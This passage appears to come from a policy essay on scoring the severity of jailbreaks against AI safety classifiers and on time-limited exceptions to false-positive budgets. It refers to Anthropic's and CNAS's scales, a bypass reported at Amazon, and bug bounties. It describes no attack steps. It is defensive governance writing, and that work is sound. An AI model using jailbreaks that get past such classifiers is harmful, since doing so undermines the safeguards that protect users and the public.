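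Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Adding the scores can hide a dangerous case. A secret, narrow technique that gives expert-level help could score 4, 0, 0 and 0, the same total as a mild technique that scores 1 on everything. The people who can raise a level have that power for cases like this, and they need to use it.

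If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and would have scored CJS-0 on the company's own scale. By that scale, the company had no grounds for an exception. The government evidently judged the danger differently, and Anthropic had an interest in a low score. Someone other than the developer should therefore do the scoring, or at least check it.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and judge its severity. CNAS's severity scale has four criteria, like Anthropic's, but includes one that Anthropic's lacks. This criterion, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also for long conversations and tasks that an agent carries out by itself. The government's response would then range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

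### A rule for exceptions

With a severity level from someone independent, a developer can decide in advance how far an exception may go. For a service with a normal false-positive budget of 0.1%, the rule might be:

| Level | Response | Highest false-positive rate | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 and CJS-1 | Wait for the next round | 0.1% | |
| CJS-2 | Block close copies of the known attack until the next round | 0.1% | |
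| CJS-3 | Release a candidate early | 0.2% | 14 days |
| CJS-4 | Release at once, and restrict access if necessary | 0.5% | 7 days |

Anthropic has committed to something similar for the most severe class. It will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

An exception should relax only the limit on how much harmless use the classifier may block. The candidate still has to stop the reported technique, including new variants of it, and everything the incumbent stopped. The developer can run those tests in hours, and a patch that lets old attacks through again isn't worth releasing. The people responsible for preventing harm and those responsible for users should both approve the exception, just as they agree on the ordinary limits.

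The expiry date matters because the patch's false positives add up every day. At ten million requests a day, a false-positive rate 0.1 percentage points higher means 140,000 more wrongly flagged requests in two weeks and 900,000 in 90 days. But the developer can't just remove the patch on the expiry date, because that would reopen the hole. If no repaired version is ready, keeping the patch should require a new approval from someone more senior, who has first seen the measured false-positive rate and a list of narrower alternatives.

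The developer should start a repair round on the day it releases the patch. The best data for this round are the harmless requests that the patch flags, such as ordinary debugging that resembles the reported technique. The developer has them labelled and splits them between training and testing, as in any other round. If the written policy caused the errors, the developer has to change the policy first, as Anthropic did for biology.

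The full test then compares the repaired version with the normal budget and with the version from before the exception. If the patch has a false-positive rate of 0.3% and the repaired version 0.2%, the repair cuts the rate by a third but leaves it at twice the 0.1% budget. Anthropic's reductions of 85% and 60% have the same weakness, because both start from safeguards the company had deliberately made stricter than it wanted.

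The full test should also include people who look for ways around the fix. Anthropic has run a bug bounty on classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly, and a repaired version would be a good candidate for one. The attackers should know which technique the patch was meant to stop, so that they can concentrate on similar ones.
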